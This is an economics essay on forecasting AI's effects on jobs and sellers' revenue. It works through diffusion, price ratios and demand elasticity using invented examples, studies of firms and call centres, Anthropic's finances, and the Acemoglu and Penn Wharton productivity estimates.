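Most of what slowed the spread of electric motors and machine tools does not apply to AI. A factory owner had to put up a new building to get the full benefit of electricity, but an office can start using a language model in an afternoon, through a web browser or software it already pays for. A workshop had to find someone who could program its new machine tool, while an office worker can instruct an AI agent in plain English. The supplier also updates the model, and models can write much of the code that connects them to a firm's databases.

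*Who Delegates to AI?* offers evidence for this view. Hyeongjae Lee, Jihyang Cheon and Lanu Kim collected about 888,000 work-related files of instructions for AI agents from GitHub. They used software to measure how closely each file's wording resembled that of nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks, then averaged the results into a score for each occupation.

The occupation scores correlated much more strongly with ratings of what AI can do (0.56) than with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for (0.26). If organisational obstacles were holding agents back, people would mostly have written files for work that already involved AI, and the technical ratings would predict little. Lee, Cheon and Kim conclude that process redesign and training "may play a smaller role than expected", at least early on. They suggest that people can build an agent almost as soon as they see a use for it, and that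 tasks needn't change to suit a general-purpose tool because the tool adapts to them.

Their data can't show that the argument holds for firms. Individuals, many of them programmers, wrote the files without needing anyone's permission, and publishing a file doesn't prove that anyone uses it at work. The score also compares each task with the average of all 888,000 files, so it partly measures how closely a job's description resembles what programmers write about. Scores were lower than expected in highly paid occupations that require a master's degree or more. Lee, Cheon and Kim can't tell whether this is because such work is hard to specify in advance or because professionals prefer not to hand it over.

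The strongest point in AI's favour is how fast it is spreading. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* compares generative AI with personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, each of which had reached 40 to 50 per cent of workers by the end of its first decade on the mass market. Bick and colleagues report that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs has risen from 33 to 45 per cent, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Revenue has also grown quickly, for example at Anthropic.

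New firms could also avoid the slow work of reorganising. An established insurer has to rebuild its claims department around AI while still paying claims, but a new insurer can design its department that way from the start, as builders of new factories could with electric motors. If new firms win enough customers, machines take over the work even if no established firm reorganises. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use in younger firms, which fits this account. New firms still need licences, capital and customers who trust them, however.

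These points are good reasons not to assume that AI will take 40 years to spread because electricity did, but they are weaker evidence of how fast AI will take over work. The adoption figures for AI include every person or firm that uses it at all, so someone who asks a chatbot to reword an e-mail once a fortnight counts as much as a firm that has handed over its whole invoicing department. The figure for machine tools, by contrast, was a count of machines installed in factories.

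### First use and reorganised work

A firm's first use of AI takes little more than a subscription. Its work is reorganised when a machine routinely does a task and staff no longer spend time on it. The diffusion share measures reorganised work, but nearly all the available statistics measure first use.

Even careful forecasters have to use the share of people who use a technology in place of the share of profitable tasks it does. Arnon defines the adoption rate as a share of the tasks that AI can profitably automate, but projects it partly from the share of workers who used a computer or the internet for their jobs and the share of employees whose firms used cloud computing. If use within each job lags behind the number of users, the forecast will predict automation too early.

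The available evidence suggests that the use of AI lags far behind what would be profitable. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If 45 per cent of workers each used it for that long in a 40-hour week, AI would be in use for 1.7 per cent of working hours. If agents became common, this measure would understate how much work had been reorganised, because a worker can start an agent in one minute and leave it to run for hours.

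The Census Bureau's longer set of questions comes closer to measuring the work itself. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of firms using AI had put it into three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Of all firms using AI, 66 per cent used it only to help people with tasks, so at most 34 per cent had used it to replace any. Of those that had replaced tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number. Since 18 per cent of firms used AI, these figures imply that fewer than 2 per cent of American firms had used it to replace more than a few tasks.

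In the same survey, firms that used AI in more functions, and firms that had spent more on changing their operations for it, were more likely to report that AI had reduced their number of employees. Once the researchers controlled for both, the number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link to job cuts. These are correlations, and a firm that already planned to cut jobs might invest in AI for that reason. The survey is still the best evidence on which measure matters for labour, and it suggests that forecasters should follow spending on changing operations for AI and the number of functions that use it more closely than how many people have tried a chatbot.

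According to Tabarrok, 2.0 per cent of firms told the bureau that AI had reduced their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3 per cent said it had increased it, and 95.7 per cent said it had made no difference. The firms answered in the winter of 2025–26, before the past year's models were released, and the share of firms using AI has grown by about a third since then.

Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but the group as a whole expected it to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 per cent over the next three. Their forecast runs to about the end of 2028, when half of American firms would be using AI if the Census trend continued.

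## Why replaced wages are neither the seller's revenue nor the jobs lost

Suppose that machines in the invented occupation have taken over work that paid $2.7 billion a year in wages, or $60,000 each to 45,000 workers. The sellers of the machines can collect that full sum as revenue while all 45,000 workers lose their jobs only if the machines cost as much as the workers did and customers buy exactly as much of the work as before. People who count jobs tend to expect both results.

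### What a seller can charge

Employers won't pay a vendor the full wage, because automating would then save them nothing. For each worker, the firm with 200 workers spends $36,000 a year on compatible tasks, and automating them would cost it $11,000 a year in set-up, checking and errors. If a vendor charged more than the remaining $25,000, the firm would do better to keep the person.

Competition pushes the price down further. Suppose the computing for one worker's tasks costs a vendor $1,500 a year and the vendor charges $25,000. A rival with a similar model can offer the service for $15,000 and still make a large profit, and another can charge even less. If nothing stops this competition, the price falls until it covers little more than computing, the vendor's other costs and an ordinary profit. The employer keeps the rest of the wage, or passes it on to its customers if its competitors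 have automated too.

The part of the wage that the vendor collects depends on the price ratio (p), which is what the buyer pays for the machine's work as a fraction of the labour cost it replaces. *AI Dark Output*, a SemiAnalysis essay on what official statistics miss, gives two extreme cases for a firm that has been buying a personnel service from an outside provider for $10,000. In the first, an AI company takes over the contract and still charges $10,000, so p is 1 and the wages do become the seller's revenue. In the second, the firm does the job itself with $10 of computing, so p is 0.001 and $9,990 of recorded economic output disappears, although the firm still gets the same service.

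SemiAnalysis expects the high price to last only where a seller has market power. It also counts about $1.5 trillion of labour cost in tasks that current AI could plausibly take over or speed up, and warns that this sum should be treated as exposed labour. Sellers would receive either $1.5 trillion or $1.5 billion a year for that work at the two extreme price ratios.

Prices in customer support, where companies adopted AI early, lie between these extremes. In F-Prime Capital's *How much labor spend will AI capture?*, a venture investor estimates that a human agent costs many companies $5 to $10 per enquiry, while AI vendors often charge about $1, which puts p between 0.1 and 0.2. About 40 per cent of a typical support budget goes on managers, technology and other fixed costs, and companies hope that AI will eventually handle 75 per cent of enquiries.

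A company that spends $10 million a year on support would therefore spend $6 million on agents, and AI would replace $4.5 million of that. The vendor would collect between $450,000 and $900,000, or 4.5 to 9 per cent of the support budget. F-Prime Capital puts the share of labour spending within AI's reach at 10 to 20 per cent, which is more than the product of its own three estimates. Even the lower figure would mean substantial revenue for a software vendor, since companies spend 10 to 30 times as much on labour as on software.

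Some sellers will keep their prices well above cost. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at NYU Stern, expects makers of basic AI tools to compete on cost, while makers of powerful tools that replace expensive labour or depend on a client's private data could charge more for longer. Brunicki, the investor who defended Anthropic's method of counting, told Nolan that specialised models built on cheap open-source systems could easily take part of Anthropic's market.

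Even at a high price, savings on wages would not bring the AI industry enough income. In 2025 the investment manager PIMCO calculated that the computing capacity then under construction could serve 4.9 billion users a month. At $20 a month each, they would pay about $1.2 trillion a year, or 4 per cent of US output. If that money came only from savings on labour, workers' share of US national income would have to fall by four percentage points. It fell by about five points between 2000 and 2010, when manufacturing moved abroad.

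That calculation assumes that employers pay AI sellers every dollar they save on wages. If AI costs 20% of the wages it replaces, employers would have to replace $6 trillion of labour, nearly a fifth of American output, to spend $1.2 trillion on AI. PIMCO concluded that investors must be counting on AI to create new products as well as to cut costs.

### Anthropic's revenue against its market

Anthropic sold $17 billion of AI services in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A year of sales at that rate would total $68 billion, less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the $30 trillion market the company was reported to be claiming.

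Anthropic's defenders can reply that its revenue growth matters more than its present revenue. Its annualised sales rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, Nolan reports. Few companies of that size have grown more than sevenfold in seven months, and the defenders can fairly say that forecasters who started from existing software budgets would have missed this growth. It evidently persuaded investors, since the shares opened 34 per cent above their offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

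Anthropic's growth rate is a poor guide to where its revenue will level off. Revenue rose by about 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. If it kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would pass $30 trillion a year in about four years. If the growth rate instead halved every quarter, a gentler slowdown than the latest one, revenue would level off at about $105 billion a year. Both projections are consistent with the accounts so far, and the second ends below the $200 billion that the company reportedly hopes for by 2030. Some of the slowdown may reflect a shortage of computing capacity rather than of customers, because Anthropic had to buy extra capacity at high short-term prices.

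Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, a little over 3 per cent of the roughly $17.6 billion it would otherwise have sold. This is far less than the fall of 47 per cent a quarter that Epoch AI estimates in the price of a given level of AI performance. The two figures are compatible if customers keep moving to newer and more capable models, because the company can then protect its revenue by selling harder tasks as the price of older ones falls.

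Anthropic keeps little of the money it collects. Its operating expenses in the quarter were $17.5 billion. Nolan attributes this partly to expensive computing and partly to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding the donation charge and share-based pay, Anthropic made a profit of 15 cents on each dollar of sales, down from 19 cents in the previous quarter. Much of any replaced wage that reaches an AI company therefore goes to the owners of chips and data centres.

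The revenue can't all come from replacing labour either. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of $10 for every $10,000, sales of $68 billion a year would mean Anthropic's models had replaced $68 trillion of labour, more than half of what the world produces in a year. At F-Prime's ratios, they would have replaced between $340 billion and $680 billion, the pay of roughly 6 million to 11 million people at $60,000 each. No study has found job losses close to that scale. Some of the replaced hours may belong to people who kept their jobs, but much of the money probably pays for AI that helps staff with their work or does things nobody did before.

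SemiAnalysis leans toward the same view. It sees anecdotal signs that much of the spending on AI is for new work, and most of the evidence it has collected shows AI assisting people rather than replacing them.

The revenue Anthropic would need to justify its valuation is a more useful figure than the claimed market. Damodaran's slides put this at nearly $1.2 trillion a year within ten years, assuming generous profit margins and the $2 trillion valuation rumoured before the share sale. If the market took 15 years to mature, Anthropic would need almost $2 trillion a year. The lower figure is nearly 18 times its present sales but only 4 per cent of the claimed $30 trillion market. A buyer of the shares could therefore accept the $30 trillion figure and still pay far too much.

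### Damodaran, Gurley and the price of a taxi

These problems may lead a forecaster to ignore labour and measure only what customers spend now. Damodaran did roughly this in June 2014, when he valued Uber at $5.9 billion just after investors had valued it at $17 billion.

According to Quartz's *What people who think Uber is worth $17 billion believe*, his three main assumptions were that the world's taxi and car-service market was worth about $100 billion a year, that Uber could win 10 per cent of it, and that the company would keep 20 per cent of each fare. Multiplied together, these give Uber $2 billion a year in revenue.

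Bill Gurley, an early Uber investor who sat on its board, replied in *How to Miss by a Mile* (Above the Crowd, 2014) that Damodaran's estimate of the market could be 25 times too low. He mainly objected that it overlooked price. If a driver needs to take $30 an hour, the fare has to be $15 with two passengers an hour but can be $10 with three. Lower fares attract more passengers, so drivers spend less time waiting, and the company can cut fares again without cutting drivers' earnings.

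People also began to use hired cars for journeys they would never have made by taxi. Couples in the suburbs took an Uber to dinner so that both could drink, and parents sent teenagers home in one. Gurley's best evidence came from San Francisco, where taxis and limousines had revenue of about $120 million a year before Uber arrived. By June 2014, Uber's chief executive was saying that the company's sales in the city were a "healthy multiple" of that. Gurley used three times the old market as a low estimate of how far it could grow with lower prices and better service.

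Gurley was unfair to Damodaran in one respect. He wrote that the estimate implied Uber would have no effect on the size of the market, but Damodaran had allowed for growth of about 40 per cent. The evidence also came from a chief executive speaking about his own company in the city where it started, and Gurley had money at stake.

Later figures suggest that Damodaran underestimated the market for rides. Goldman Sachs's robotaxi forecast implies that American ride-hailing alone will be worth about $88 billion in 2030, nearly as much as he estimated for all the taxis and hired cars in the world.

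But Gurley also multiplied a billion cars by $6,000 a year to get $6 trillion, the cost of car ownership, and suggested that Uber could take some of that. Uber would cite the same sum when it sold shares in 2019. In his reply, *Possible, Plausible and Probable*, Damodaran (2014) conceded that Gurley knew the company better and that his account was more likely to be right. He still treated the replacement of private cars as only a possibility and added $2 billion to $3 billion to Uber's value for it, and twelve years later most Americans still drive themselves.

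Damodaran divided markets into possible, plausible and probable ones. Suburban trips turned out to be probable, but a forecaster in 2014 could have learned this only by watching what customers did when prices fell, not from taxi receipts or the cost of car ownership.

Counts of existing jobs also include only work that somebody now pays for. A company that would have bought one $2,000 review of published research a year may order one before every project if the price falls to $2. Nobody is paid to do those extra reviews now, so the count leaves them out. A job count can therefore be too low for some services, even though it is far too high for most.

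### How much more people buy

Economists measure the response to lower prices by the demand elasticity (e), the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 per cent. When e is 0.5, a 1 per cent price cut raises purchases by 0.5 per cent, so customers spend less in total. When e is 1, their spending stays the same, and above 1 it rises. Gurley said that Uber's elasticity was high but didn't publish a number.

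The elasticity affects both the seller's revenue and the number of jobs. In the invented occupation, each unit of output needs $100 of labour, of which $60 is for compatible tasks. Employers automate all of those tasks at a price ratio of 0.2, so the machine's work costs $12 and the remaining human work costs $40. If, for simplicity, we ignore set-up and checking, keep pay at $60,000, and assume that competition forces employers to pass on the whole saving, the price of a unit falls from $100 to $52.

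| Demand elasticity (e) | Output compared with before | Seller's revenue | Jobs, from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | $7.2 billion | 400,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | $10.0 billion | 555,000 |
| 1 | 1.9 times | $13.8 billion | 769,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 times | $19.2 billion | 1,067,000 |
| 2.5 | 5.1 times | $36.9 billion | 2,051,000 |

Counting automatable jobs gives a forecast of $36 billion in revenue for the seller and 600,000 lost jobs, but no row of the table contains both. If demand doesn't respond at all, the 600,000 jobs are lost, but the seller collects only a fifth of the predicted revenue. The seller reaches $36 billion only if customers buy five times as much, and the occupation then employs twice as many people as before. Both results could happen together only if the seller charged the full wage, and employers would then have no reason to buy.

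In this example, employment would stay the same if the price elasticity of demand were about 1.4. This break-even elasticity would be higher if employers kept some of the savings as profit, or if rent and materials made up much of the price, because the price would then fall less. Demand for many services is probably less elastic than that. Households wouldn't buy many more wills, for example, if the price fell.

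High elasticities also can't last through very large price falls. If the price of a research review drops from $2,000 to $2 and e is 1, a firm that used to buy 100 a year would buy 100,000, which is more than its staff could read unless machines did the reading.

Customers who save money on one service spend some of it on others, which creates jobs outside the occupation that lost them. Employers also create new tasks, such as deciding what an AI agent may do, testing it and dealing with its failures, and firms already employ specialists to build AI applications. Forecasters have greatly overestimated this kind of work before, for example by predicting 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, and machines may take over many of the new tasks.

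Falling wages can also slow automation. The insurance clerk on $30 an hour costs 60 cents a claim, while AI costs 50 cents. If displaced clerks compete for the remaining jobs and the wage falls to $24, the clerk costs 48 cents a claim and the employer has no reason to switch. The clerk keeps the job but earns 20 per cent less, a harm that a count of lost jobs would leave out. Falling wages can delay automation only while the price of AI is fairly steady, because they could not fall fast enough to match a 13-fold price drop in a year.

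### Inside firms that adopted AI

These effects work in opposite directions, so researchers need data to find the net effect. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, following firms from 2010 to 2023. They identified the employees who built AI applications at each firm from a large collection of résumés held by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. They used language models to extract what each application did and compared the descriptions with O\*NET's tasks. They treated a task as exposed in a firm if one of the firm's applications closely resembled it.

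They first tested whether employers kept asking for the skills involved. They compared tasks within the same occupation, firm and year, and found that when a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher (a large but ordinary difference), demand for it in later job advertisements fell by about 2 per cent. They took this as evidence that AI was replacing people in those tasks.

The effect on a whole job depended on how AI was spread across its tasks. Suppose AI can do 40 per cent of the work in each of two occupations. In the first, it can do two of the five tasks completely, such as filing a consultant's expense reports, and the consultant can spend the time saved on clients. In the second, it can do 40 per cent of every task, as a chatbot might in customer service, so workers have no unaffected task to move to. Average exposure is the same, but Hampole and colleagues expected the first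 occupation to do much better.

They also had to account for firms choosing whether to adopt AI. A growing firm might both hire more people and buy more AI, which would make AI appear to create jobs. They therefore used the universities where each firm had usually recruited. If State Street hires mainly from Boston University and that university starts to produce more AI graduates, State Street can adopt AI more cheaply than a bank that recruits elsewhere, whatever State Street's prospects. They measured the effect of the AI that firms adopted because of such differences.

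A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure reduced its share of a firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5 per cent. An occupation one standard deviation higher on both measures would lose roughly half as much of its share as its average exposure alone suggests.

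Firms that adopted AI also grew faster in sales, profits and employment, which offset much of the remaining job losses. Within firms, well-paid and highly exposed occupations shrank by about 3.1 per cent relative to the least exposed. But when Hampole and colleagues included the growth of the firms employing them, these occupations' share of all jobs rose slightly. The worst-affected group, in business, finance and engineering, lost almost 2 per cent of its share over five years. Food preparation workers also lost share, although AI could do little of their work, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

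The food workers' loss is a reason to be cautious about the good news. When a firm grows by taking customers from competitors, its new jobs come partly at the expense of jobs elsewhere. The study measures shares of employment, which always add up to 100 per cent, so it can't show whether AI raised or lowered the total. It also misses firms that bought their AI from outside suppliers, and it ends in 2023, before most firms had used a language model. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to operate with newer AI, but the balance of gains and losses could easily be different now.

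### Fewer jobs for beginners

Evidence from the years since then is mixed. The clearest signs of harm are in the hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds, where del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report a fall of 13 per cent and Massenkoff and McCrory report a fall of 14 per cent. Neither finding contradicts the studies that detect no effect on employment as a whole.

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and recruits 10,000 a year, of whom 3,000 are under 26. If employers cut hiring of that group by 13 per cent and change nothing else, they take on 390 fewer people. The effect on those 390 is severe, but they are only 0.4 per cent of the occupation, too few for Massenkoff and McCrory's method to detect. Unemployment figures by occupation also classify people by their last job, so graduates who never got a first job aren't counted in the occupation they had hoped to join.

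Cutting junior jobs also distorts pay figures. If a firm has five juniors on $40,000 and five seniors on $100,000, average pay is $70,000. If it removes three juniors, the average rises to almost $83,000 even though nobody has had a rise. SemiAnalysis reports this pattern in the most exposed parts of the American economy, where employment has fallen relative to other sectors while average wages have risen faster. A reader who saw only the wages might conclude that AI was making these workers more valuable.

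Technology companies' over-hiring during the pandemic could explain part of the fall, because beginners are usually the first to suffer when firms stop hiring. Researchers also found only tiny effects in Denmark, which is a reason to doubt that language models reduce employment wherever people use them.

A 2022 study by Acemoglu and others, cited by Hampole and colleagues, found a similar contrast with earlier AI. Workplaces with many AI-exposed staff advertised fewer non-AI jobs, but the study detected no effect on employment or wages in the exposed occupations as a whole.

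If employers adjust mainly by hiring fewer beginners, job losses will build up slowly as older workers retire. A forecaster could not work out that timing from a count of today's jobs.

### Call centres

Call-centre work seems to suit automation unusually well. Much of it is short, similar conversations that companies have already recorded, and vendors sell machines that replace the agent for the whole conversation. F-Prime's figures imply that AI could take over 45 per cent of a support department's spending, and presumably a similar share of its jobs, if machines handled 75 per cent of enquiries, which is the share companies are aiming for.

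Global call-centre employment has fallen by 5.3 per cent from its peak in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). That is about an eighth of the fall the count implies. Part of the gap arises because the 75 per cent figure is a hope for the future. F-Prime says AI handled 50 per cent of chats and e-mails early on. With that figure, the count would still come to 30 per cent of spending, less an allowance for phone calls, which machines handle less often.

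The 5.3 per cent fall in employment may understate or overstate AI's effect. Employment had been growing for more than a decade, so it should be compared with the number of jobs that would exist if growth had continued. If that growth had been 3 per cent a year, for example, employment would now be about 13 per cent below its old path. But companies may have cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. Revelio's evidence for a connection is that the decline began in rich countries and coincided with the arrival of chatbots.

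Many people who leave call centres don't become unemployed. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those who moved on found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. A job count would record each of them as a lost job worth a full year's wage, when each loses only the difference between the old wage and the new one.

In the Philippines, one of the world's largest suppliers of call-centre workers, counting automatable jobs may predict even the wrong direction for employment. The industry's association says its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as the *Straits Times* reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). The total includes back-office work such as processing invoices, so call-centre jobs alone may have grown less or even fallen. The association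 also has reason to publish encouraging numbers.

Growth there can coincide with the global decline because automation saves less where workers cost less. Where an agent costs $8 per enquiry, a chatbot at $1 saves $7. If a Filipino agent can handle the same enquiry for $1.50, the chatbot saves 50 cents, and a few badly handled complaints could cost more than that. An American company could reasonably give its simplest enquiries to a chatbot and move the rest from Ohio to Manila. Employment in Manila would then rise as long as companies moved more work there than they automated.

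## A forecast with the missing terms put back

The job count leaves out four terms: the profitable share (f), the diffusion share (d), the price ratio (p) and the demand elasticity (e). A forecaster who adds them to the count gets two estimates, one of the sellers' revenue and one of the number of jobs.

### Finishing the invented occupation

The invented occupation has a million workers, $60 billion of pay and a compatible share of 0.6, which gives the "addressable" $36 billion. Suppose that in the forecast year half of that work is cheaper to do by machine. (The 0.75 used earlier allowed only for firms that were too small.) Firms have handed over 40 per cent of the profitable half, and sellers charge a quarter of the wage. At unchanged output, the sellers' yearly revenue is

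N × w × s × f × d × p

or $60 billion × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25. That comes to $1.8 billion, a twentieth of the addressable figure.

The number of jobs takes a few more steps. Machines now do s × f × d of the work, which is 12 per cent, so each unit of output needs only 88 per cent of the labour it did before. A unit that used to cost $100 now costs $88 for people and $3 for machines, or $91 in all. If employers pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 9 per cent and customers buy more. With an elasticity of 0.5 they buy 4.8 per cent more, and 0.88 × 1.048 is 0.92, so the occupation loses about 8 per cent of its jobs. In general,

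change in jobs = (1 − sfd) × (1 − sfd(1 − p))^(−e) − 1

The first bracket is the labour still needed for each unit. The second is the new price, which raises sales by an amount that depends on the elasticity, e. If s, f, d and p stay the same, jobs fall by 3 per cent when e is 1 and rise by 6 per cent when e is 2.

The formula treats labour as the employer's only cost. If other costs made up half the price, the loss at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 10 per cent instead of 8.

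### Fast, cheap AI

Now suppose AI spreads quickly and costs little. Machines are cheaper for 90 per cent of the compatible work, firms have handed over 90 per cent of that, and AI sellers charge a tenth of the wage. Machines then do 49 per cent of all the work in the occupation. The price of a unit falls by 44 per cent, and at an elasticity of 0.5 customers buy a third more. Despite the extra demand, the occupation loses 31 per cent of its jobs, about 315,000, which is more than half of the 600,000 losses forecast by counting automatable jobs.

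The sellers collect $2.9 billion at the old output, or $3.9 billion including the extra sales. Job losses are about four times those in the first case, while revenue roughly doubles. If competition cut the price ratio from 0.1 to 0.01, the sellers would collect about $400 million a year, and the occupation would still lose 29 per cent of its jobs. So an AI company's disappointing sales are weak evidence that AI is taking over little work.

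The next table starts from the first case, with e at 0.5, and varies one term at a time. The range for f runs roughly from the result for firms that build their own vision systems to the result for systems shared across the economy. The range for p extends above and below the 0.1 to 0.2 seen in customer support. The other ranges are guesses.

| Term | Range | Seller revenue at unchanged output | Change in jobs |
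|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible share (s) | 0.3 to 0.8 | $0.9 billion to $2.4 billion | −4% to −10% |
| Profitable share (f) | 0.25 to 0.9 | $0.9 billion to $3.2 billion | −4% to −14% |
| Diffusion share (d) | 0.1 to 0.8 | $0.45 billion to $3.6 billion | −2% to −16% |
| Price ratio (p) | 0.05 to 0.5 | $0.36 billion to $3.6 billion | −7% to −9% |
| Demand elasticity (e) | 0 to 2 | $1.8 billion | −12% to +6% |

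The price ratio affects revenue more than any other term but hardly affects jobs. Jobs depend most on the elasticity, the only term here that can turn a loss into a gain, and next on the diffusion share. An investor studying an occupation should therefore research the price ratio first, while a trade union should start with the elasticity.

### Terms that move together

The table also makes the method look more precise than it is, because it varies one term at a time and treats the other four as known exactly. The sellers would collect about $22 million a year if s, f, d and p were all at the bottom of their ranges, and $17 billion, more than 700 times as much, if all four were at the top.

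The terms are also not independent. A more capable model raises f, because it needs less checking, and probably raises d, because managers trust it sooner. It may lower p if several companies sell something similar, and a lower price makes more work profitable to automate. Multiplying a best guess for each term ignores these links, so the forecast can be too high or too low.

Suppose a forecaster thinks two futures are equally likely. In one, AI models turn out weak and unreliable. In the other, they are strong, and several vendors compete to sell them. The average values of f, d and p across the two futures are the same as in the first case.

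| | Weak models | Strong models | Average of the two outcomes | Outcome from average terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable share (f) | 0.1 | 0.9 | | 0.5 |
| Diffusion share (d) | 0.1 | 0.7 | | 0.4 |
| Price ratio (p) | 0.4 | 0.1 | | 0.25 |
| Seller revenue | $0.14 billion | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Change in jobs | −0.4% | −23% | −12% | −8% |

Multiplying the averages overstates the expected revenue by half and understates the expected job loss by a third. It also gives a job loss of 8 per cent, when the forecaster expects either almost no change or a loss of nearly a quarter of the jobs, so a training college that plans for 8 per cent will be wrong in both cases.

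If the price ratio were 0.25 in both futures, perhaps because one company dominated the market, the expected revenue would be $2.9 billion, and the $1.8 billion would be too low instead of too high.

Double counting can only lower the forecast. Suppose a hospital group won't let AI authorise prescriptions because of the legal risk. One researcher records the risk as a cost, which lowers f, and another records the ban as slow adoption, which lowers d. If such bans cover half the work and both terms include them, the forecaster multiplies by 0.25 where 0.5 would be right. Since f and d are fractions, each further fraction a sceptic adds makes the forecast smaller, even if it measures nothing new. Five overlapping terms of 0.8 each would cut an estimate by two-thirds.

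These are good reasons to give a range and to say which terms move together, but they don't justify leaving the terms out. A forecaster who reports $36 billion has in effect set f, d and p to 1, which is also a guess, and a much worse one for the near future.

### Acemoglu's 2024 estimate

Economists have published forecasts that include some of these terms. Most of them predict productivity instead of jobs or sales, but the arithmetic is similar. The best known is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, he multiplied four numbers:

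- 20 per cent of the economy consists of tasks exposed to AI
- 23 per cent of those tasks are profitable to automate
- AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost of each task
- labour makes up 53.5 per cent of the value of the exposed work

The product is a ten-year gain of 0.66 per cent in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The matching figure for the invented occupation is sfd(1 − p), the 9 per cent fall in unit cost.

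Acemoglu's calculation therefore includes versions of s and f, and uses a saving in place of 1 − p. It leaves out d because he assumed that firms would automate all the profitable tasks within the decade, and it does not estimate sellers' revenue. His 27 per cent saving is far below the 75 per cent in the invented occupation because it comes from early experiments in which AI helped call-centre staff and writers do their jobs.

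Acemoglu assumed that AI's abilities would stay close to those of 2023. He took the exposure figure from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and the 23 per cent from Svanberg and colleagues' result for computer vision in firms that build their own systems. He applied the 23 per cent to language models, which firms mostly rent. With the 88 per cent that Svanberg and colleagues found for shared systems, his formula gives about 2.5 per cent instead of 0.66.

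In a 2024 article for Fortune, Acemoglu acknowledged that models might soon do much more than the 4.6 per cent of tasks he had assumed, or transform scientific research. An online critique, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, argues that he claimed to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excluded the most important ways it could act.

Newer models have made Acemoglu's inputs out of date. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of 13 language models. At a fixed rate per task, those with a model earned 81 per cent more per minute, and each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by another 8 per cent. Merali projected that trend five years ahead, to a gain of 175 per cent. Putting that figure into Acemoglu's formula gave a productivity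 gain of 20 per cent over the decade, 30 times the original result.

Much of that increase comes from how Merali filled in the formula. He left out the profitable share, reasoning that computing costs little beside professional wages, but computing was seldom the main cost of automating a task. Restoring the 23 per cent lowers his answer from 20 per cent to 4.6. He also entered 175 per cent as the saving, though that figure is the rise in output per minute. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per minute costs 64 per cent less per task. Using 64 per cent as the saving, still without the profitable share, gives 7 per cent instead of 20.

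The experiment could equally have understated what AI can do. Participants used a plain chatbot, and their gains were small on tasks that involved several steps with other software, which today's agents do themselves.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55 per cent over a decade, with some 5 per cent of tasks profitably automated in the near term.

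Productivity data can't yet show how large AI's effect will be. Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson estimated American productivity growth at about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average for the past decade, and took this as a sign that AI's gains had begun to arrive. But the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on productivity and jobs look small so far, and they think the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. Acemoglu's forecast amounts to less than 0.07 percentage points a year, too small to detect in figures that move by a whole point for other reasons.

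### The Penn Wharton projection

In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a forecast by Arnon that includes a date. Arnon kept Acemoglu's framework and multiplied the result by an adoption rate. He based the adoption curve on the older technologies he had compared with AI, such as personal computers, and assumed that firms would almost fully adopt generative AI within about 15 years. He estimated that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, nearly 3 per cent by 2055 and 3.7 per cent by 2075.

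Arnon estimated the exposed share of the economy, s, at 40 per cent, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both used the same ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from how they read one category, tasks in which AI could do 50 to 90 per cent of the work. Eloundou and colleagues had given that category a score of 0.5 for convenience. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half the work, and left those tasks out because he counted a task only if AI could do more than half of it. Arnon used the original definition and counted the tasks as ones where AI could do 70 per cent of the work.

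Arnon kept the 23 per cent from computer vision, so just under 10 per cent of the economy is affected at first. Both that share and the saving on each task, which starts at 25 per cent, rise over the following decades. Unlike Acemoglu, he therefore allows for some improvement in AI, but not for new products, new kinds of task or faster research. Kent Smetters, who directs the group, said in the Concord Coalition's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that the forecast is for the type of AI now prevalent.

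Workers have since taken up AI faster than the older technologies he based his curve on. But firms may not reorganise work around AI until well after workers first use it, so the forecast may still prove about right, or even too high.

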